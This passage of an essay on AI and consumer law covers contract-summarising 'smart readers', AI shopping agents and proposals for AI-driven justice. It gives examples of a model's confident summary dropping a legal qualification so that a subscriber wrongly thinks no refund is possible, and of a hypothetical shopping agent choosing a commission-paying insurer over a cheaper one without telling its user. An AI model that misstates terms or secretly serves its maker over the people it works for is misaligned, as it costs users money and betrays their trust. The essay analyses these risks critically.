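The Amazon and Airbnb versions in the table make the contract look milder than it is, while the arbitration version makes it look harsher. A consumer may therefore accept a risk she has not noticed, or give up a right she still has. Arbel and Becher raised the second danger in their 2022 article, worrying that people would comply with unenforceable terms if smart readers did not point them out.

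### The Netflix refund clause

A sixth clause, on cancelling Netflix, shows how this can happen. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, records the original wording: "To the extent permitted by the applicable law, payments are non-refundable". The sentence also rules out refunds for partial subscription periods and unused content.

GPT-4's version dropped the qualification about the law. According to the summary on Arbel's site, it stated that Netflix cannot refund payments. The text was at a sixth- or seventh-grade reading level and had 16% fewer words, so it was an improvement by the study's measures.

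Suppose a subscriber lives in a country whose law entitles her to a refund when she cancels mid-month. The original clause preserves that right because it rules out refunds only as far as the law allows. But according to the simplified clause, no refund is possible. If she believes it, she won't ask for one, and Netflix will keep money it owes her.

The term can be simplified without this omission. "Netflix does not give refunds unless the law where you live requires it" is 13 words long and scores at about grade 5 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. It has the same legal effect as the original and is easier to read than GPT-4's version.

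Even with this sentence, the subscriber would have to find out what her country's law requires, which she is unlikely to do over half a month's subscription fee. The best answer would name her country and tell her whether she is owed money. To give that answer, a smart reader would need to draw on the law as well as the contract, which is a much more demanding task than the one Arbel and Becher set.

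A recent dispute over another Netflix clause shows why a smart reader may need more than the contract itself. Fortune (2026) reports that an Italian court ruled against Netflix over its price increases. The terms let subscribers cancel if they disliked a new price but did not give specific reasons for increases, and under Italian and EU law the freedom to cancel does not amount to consent. The summary "Netflix can raise your price, and you can cancel if you disagree" would have been faithful to the clause but would have misinformed subscribers about their rights.

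This complicates Arbel and Becher's main defence of smart readers, which is that an imperfect summary is better than not reading at all. They accept that the tools cannot replace a qualified lawyer and recommend them for everyday transactions in which nobody would hire one. Their defence seems right for most clauses, but a confident and mistaken summary may deter a subscriber from writing to Netflix to ask for her money, when she might have done so if she had read nothing.

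### After the 2023 models

The scores in the study are out of date. In an interview with the American Arbitration Association, *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, Hoffman described a paper he and Arbel worked on in 2023 and 2024 as "so many generations ago", and *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* tested models that are at least as old. Current models can take in a whole consumer contract at once, so it no longer has to be split into chunks, and they are much less likely to confuse one legal term with another. These improvements do less to stop a seller from testing its wording on the same model before publishing it, or a court from expecting everyone to have used the app.

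Consumers can benefit from these tools without using them directly. In the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Liberatore describes a study in which Truffe.net used ChatGPT to look for the most insidious clauses in the terms and privacy policies of popular platforms. One organisation can publish such findings for everyone, and it has time to check the model's output against the contract. The 2022 article also proposed that agencies use smart readers for oversight. This may be their most promising use because it does not depend on millions of people opening an app, and sellers have nothing to gain by offering better terms to the few who do.

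Judges may also use language models to work out what a contract means, which was the subject of Arbel and Hoffman's paper on "generative interpretation". Arbel and Becher warned that a court might adopt a smart reader's mistaken paraphrase in place of the contract's own words, which in the Netflix example would cost the subscriber her refund a second time.

The opposite case, where a consumer relies on a summary more generous than the contract, is harder. If the streaming company supplied the smart reader, it would be fair to hold the company to the summary, because it chose the tool and could have checked the output. If the subscriber found the tool herself, the company has promised her only what is in its own terms, and her complaint is against the tool's maker.

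## AI shopping agents and AI in the legal system

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for, chooses and may buy goods for a person with little or no approval at each step. Unlike a smart reader, which explains a contract and leaves the consumer to decide whether to accept it, an agent can also make that decision. Becher and Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, wrote about these agents in *The End of Shopping*, an article for the William & Mary Law Review. The abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents*, describes systems that can open accounts, cancel subscriptions and complete purchases without human oversight.

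Every major AI company has already released a shopping agent, according to Bartholomew in UBNow's *Will AI spell an end to shopping?* (2026). Bartholomew and Becher's article for The Conversation, *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (2026), cites a survey by the consultancy Bain & Company in which many people reported using some AI help, but most did not want an agent to complete a purchase on its own.

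### Consumer law without a human shopper

Bartholomew and Becher summarised their argument in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review in July 2026. Their premise is that consumer law assumes a person deliberates at some point in the transaction. Truth-in-lending rules require lenders to tell borrowers what a loan costs, and trademarks help shoppers recognise who made a product. If software buys something while its owner is asleep, there may be nobody to weigh this information.

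Christoph Busch of the University of Osnabrück sees similar problems in European Union law, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. But he is more hopeful about disclosure, because an agent can read long disclosures in full and pick out what matters to its user. The law might therefore require sellers to give agents more detail than they give people. Busch also expects consumer protection to start earlier, when someone sets up an agent and tells it how much it may spend. If Busch is right, disclosures that no human reads can still help people make better purchases, provided the agent works for the buyer.

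Bartholomew and Becher fear that dominant retail platforms could control the leading AI shopping agents and use them to favour their own products, and a biased algorithm is harder to detect than a biased salesperson. They also cite research showing that AI shopping systems can increase spending and make people less likely to return goods. Mastercard reports that shoppers who use its assistant, Shopping Muse, are 15% to 20% more likely to buy than those who use traditional search.

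These findings show that the systems influence people, but not that the influence is harmful. A shopper who quickly finds shoes that fit is also more likely to buy them and less likely to return them. To detect steering, a researcher would have to compare the agent's choice with the best option available to that shopper.

Bartholomew and Becher argue that even a perfectly loyal shopping agent could do harm, because shopping has personal and social value. People express their values by buying fair-trade coffee or joining a boycott, and they enjoy waiting for a holiday they have booked. Comparing products also builds habits of judgement that carry over into civic life. An agent trained on someone's past purchases might keep buying for the person she used to be, which Bartholomew and Becher call "freezing the self".

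They cite a study of travel bookings in which participants, once told that their choices were predictable, deliberately picked trips that did not match their stated preferences. People evidently value control over what they buy. But the study also suggests, as the Bain survey does, that many will resist full automation even without help from the law. The claim about civic life is the most speculative part of the argument, since routine purchases such as car insurance renewals have probably made few people better citizens.

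### Switching insurer and buying a gift

The essay and the abstract contain five main proposals:

| Proposal | What it would require | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic nutrition label | A standard disclosure of an agent's sources, seller affiliations and weighting of recommendations, checked by outside auditors | Hidden steering |
| Data portability | A way to move preferences, purchase history and an agent profile to a competing company | Being locked in to one agent |
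| Off button | A control that lets the user disable automation | Loss of choices with relational, cultural or political meaning |
| Age limits | A minimum age for using agents | Probably the loss of shopping skills among people who never had to learn them |
| Sunset clauses | Automatic expiry unless legislators renew the rules | Rules that no longer fit the technology |

Switching insurers is a good example of a task for shopping agents. Bartholomew notes that people stay in bad deals because changing providers is a hassle, and that celebrity endorsements and prices ending in 99 cents won't sway an agent. Suppose a driver pays $1,200 a year, and her agent finds two equivalent policies at $900 and $950. It chooses the $950 policy because that insurer pays the agent's maker a commission. She saves $250 and is probably delighted, but she has no way of knowing she could have saved another $50.

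A nutrition label would show her that the agent favours affiliated insurers, if she read it. But people who skip the fine print may skip the label too. Bartholomew concedes to UBNow that individuals would find it too hard to work out whether a recommendation is trustworthy, so he wants trusted third parties to certify the agents. The audit would therefore probably protect consumers more than the label would. An auditor could test the agent on thousands of invented drivers and count how often it passed over a better policy, but someone would first have to decide how to weigh a lower price against a better record of paying claims.

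Portability would let the driver leave once she learned about the commissions. American law has only recently started to support third parties who help consumers. *Consumer Agents* (2026), in the Washington University Law Review, traces this delay to the New Deal, when lawmakers strengthened labour unions for workers and stockbrokers for investors but ignored those who might help consumers. It also describes newer laws that require some dominant businesses to give digital helpers access to data. However, portability would not solve the problem of the frozen self, because the driver's old profile would move with her.

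Gifts raise almost the opposite difficulties. Bartholomew imagines a system that remembers an anniversary, works out what the user's partner most wants and orders it without any input. If the agent is unbiased and the present excellent, an audit would find nothing wrong. But the user has put in none of the effort and attention that the partner values in a gift.

The off button is meant for such cases. It would help someone whose agent buys things by default but who wants to choose this present herself, though not the partner of someone who is happy to let the agent choose. The law can hardly force people to be thoughtful. A better design might have the agent suggest a few presents and let the giver choose, which would keep some of the effort and most of the convenience.

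The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would allow finer control than an off button. It would require users' authorisation to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and agents would have to keep records of their actions that an auditor could examine. The driver could then let her agent compare policies but not switch them.

The sunset clauses follow Becher's earlier advice to make consumer laws temporary, but they fit awkwardly with the rest of the argument. Bartholomew and Becher want regulators to act now because the industries that benefit from delay are likely to block later reforms. Those industries could also block the renewal of an expiring law. A mandatory review with published evidence would reduce this risk, since the rules would stay in force unless legislators repealed them.

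### Who is responsible for the agent

The driver's agent also accepted a contract for her. Suppose the new policy excludes drivers under 25, and her 22-year-old son crashes the car. Whether the exclusion binds her depends partly on how the law classifies the software.

Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, argues that an AI agent is a tool and not a legal agent. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for a principal, owes that principal loyalty and can be liable for losses. Software is not a person and has no assets to pay with. Mik (2026) reviews DeMott's article with approval in *A Warning on Agentic AI*.

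DeMott would still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe that somebody is authorized to act for a principal. Mik doubts that this is necessary, because people are already responsible for the tools they use. She also doubts that customers see a company and its shopping bot as two separate entities. On either view, the insurer could probably hold the driver to the policy.

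The driver might be even worse off if the law treated the software as her legal agent. Agency law assumes that a principal knows the material facts her agent knows. Because the agent read the exclusion, the law would treat the driver as having known about it, and she could no longer argue that the term surprised her. DeMott thinks this doctrine of imputed knowledge could simplify lawsuits involving opaque AI systems, but Mik warns that it is difficult to extract what a neural network "knows". The doctrine is more appealing when applied to a company that deploys an agent than to a consumer who uses one.

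In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology point out that computer science and law both recognise the problem of incomplete instructions. The instruction "Find me cheaper insurance", for example, does not mention the son. In a later article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Desai and Riedl argue that computer science can deal with legal concerns about AI agents better than new rules modelled on human agents can. They propose that an agent should explain its plan before it acts, so that the user can catch mistakes, and that the legal idea of loyalty should guide value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

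One line saying that the new policy excluded drivers under 25 would have prevented the driver's problem. But a developer that earns commissions has little reason to build a loyal agent. Christina Lee of the University of San Diego calls such developers "shadow principals" because they influence the agent without the user seeing it, and she would adapt fiduciary duties to cover them. Loyal agents therefore require both Desai and Riedl's methods, which make them possible, and Bartholomew and Becher's audits, which give companies a reason to build them.

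Bartholomew calls alignment, in the commercial sense of serving the shopper's interests, most important in setting the technology on the right path. Despite Becher's fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, his Regulatory Review essay with Bartholomew discusses risks to consumers, markets and social life, not catastrophic risk.

In *Big Mistake(s)* (2025), Becher and Tal Zarsky argue for reviving the contract defence of mistake, which lets a court undo a contract made on a false assumption. They think users should in some circumstances be able to void their contracts with online platforms, avoid terms that limit access to justice, and seek restitution for the data, time and attention they gave. The article's abstract does not mention AI, but a driver who believed that her shopping agent was neutral could make a similar argument, and her $50 would be much easier to value than a year of someone's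 attention.

### Superjustice

Becher is more optimistic about AI in courts and legal services. He has developed his ideas on this subject with Benjamin Alarie, a tax scholar at the University of Toronto who coined the term "legal singularity" in 2016. Alarie says in U of T Magazine's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Lawyer* that "law is fundamentally a system of prediction." He co-founded the legal AI company Blue J and is its chief executive, so he has a commercial interest in the changes he recommends.

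In *LexOptima* (2025), Alarie and Becher propose a legal system that uses decentralised, community-driven data and algorithms to tailor law to its context in real time and provide personalised legal services. They expect it to improve access to justice and reduce bias, but acknowledge serious obstacles, including data privacy, resistance from those who profit from the present system, opaque algorithms and the need for human oversight.

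Their next article, *Legal Order in the Age of AI Agents* (2026), also considers AI software that can take actions. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, AI agents could give more people access to legal knowledge and shift lawyers' work from resolving disputes to preventing them. For example, an agent might have helped the Netflix subscriber with a possible refund claim before she cancelled.

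The article's most ambitious idea is "algorithmic constitutionalism," in which AI systems would themselves embed and enforce constitutional norms, so that those norms would no longer depend on courts alone. For example, a welfare agency's software might block the agency from stopping a claimant's payment before a hearing. This would protect people who never go to court. But lawyers disagree about what counts as a fair hearing, and whoever programmed the check would have to settle the question for every claimant.

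Becher and Alarie (2026) use the title of their book *Superjustice* to mean a legal system in which people and AI together deliver cheaper, faster and more personalised justice. Oxford University Press scheduled the book for 30 July 2026. Their framework, CRISPR-J, is named after the gene-editing technique and stands for Cost-effective, Rapid, Inclusive, Smart, Predictive, Resilient Justice. *Superjustice* also covers the changes such a system would require in legal education, professional roles and institutions.

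Under personalised law, rules adapt to individual circumstances. Alarie had already explored the idea in *The Legal Singularity* (2023), written with Abdi Aidid. One example in the book is a speed limit that depends on the driver's experience. A novice might be limited to 80 kilometres an hour on a road where an experienced driver may go 100.

In November 2026, Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Bookworm* (2026) recommended *Superjustice*, with a description of the book but no review. Alarie has promoted it in interviews, including the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From legal scarcity to legal abundance*, where he argues that legal scholarship has become too pessimistic. The most detailed criticism of this line of thought is about *The Legal Singularity*, and only some of it applies to the newer book.

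### Prediction, equal treatment and the right to object

Aidid and Alarie predicted that law would reach "functional completeness", in which practically any legal question has an immediate and just answer. Alschner (2023), in *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, welcomes their optimism but finds a gap between this goal and their method, because a fully specified law would give people certainty and machine learning gives only probabilities. A model might correctly classify a worker as an independent contractor in four cases out of five, which is useful to a lawyer but still leaves one worker in five with the wrong answer. Legal data are also scarcer and less complete than traffic data, for example.

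Models have improved greatly since Alschner wrote, and he expected language models to do more for public understanding of law than anything before them. But better models can't remove the uncertainty that comes from missing facts or from judges who disagree. The objection is weaker against *Superjustice*, which proposes using prediction alongside human judgement.

Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, also criticises *The Legal Singularity*. He accepts that courts are slow, expensive and hard to reach, but denies that automated prediction is the solution. In his view, it would hide discretion in the choice of training data, the thresholds a system uses and the handling of exceptions. A judge who refuses a claim gives reasons that a higher court can reject, whereas a claimant who falls just below a threshold may not know that somebody chose it.

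Markou cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as one case where this problem has reached courts and public inquiries. The scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, and many recipients had to disprove debts they did not owe. Markou argues that delay, reasons and open argument, which he calls "structured friction", keep law accountable, and that a system without them would no longer be law. The last claim is too strong, because much of the delay in an overloaded court serves nobody. But his point about discretion also applies to *Superjustice*, because someone must choose the data and thresholds, even if it is a community instead of a company.

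Another of Markou's arguments is less convincing now because it describes a statistical model trained on past decisions. He and Simon Deakin hold that machine learning can model how courts correct past errors but not how they extend old legal words to new facts. Markou adds, citing Reuben Binns, that a new precedent can overrule an old one, while a new data point is only added to the existing data. A current language model can read yesterday's judgment and apply it today, so the harder question is who gives its answer legal authority.

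The personalised speed limit raises a problem of equal treatment. Stricter rules for novices are easy to defend because inexperience is dangerous, but a system that also considered a driver's neighbourhood could unintentionally impose lower limits on poorer people. Drivers would struggle to notice because each would know only her own limit. Szilagyi (2026), writing about automated law in general rather than Becher and Alarie's proposal, warns in *The Rule of Law After Artificial Intelligence* that law built on biased data from the past makes a more equal future harder to achieve.

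AI may not reduce legal costs either. In *Why AI Won't Revolutionize Law (At Least Not Yet)*, Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues (2026) discuss the bottlenecks that prevent it from doing so. In an ordinary lawsuit, for instance, both sides might file many more motions if they could draft them for almost nothing, and the judge would still have to read them all.

Becher's own work on shopping supports Markou's objection about access more than it supports the others. Markou argues that control over legal AI, through procurement, vendors and data partnerships, would be even more unequal than access to litigation is now. Bartholomew and Becher similarly fear that shopping agents will become market infrastructure run by a few platforms. Their remedies would suit legal AI too. Outside auditors could test a court's software for bias, and a right to a human judge would serve as its off button. Courts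 could still clear most of their backlog if only a small share of people used that right, but using it would have to be cheap and simple enough for someone who had just lost her welfare payments.
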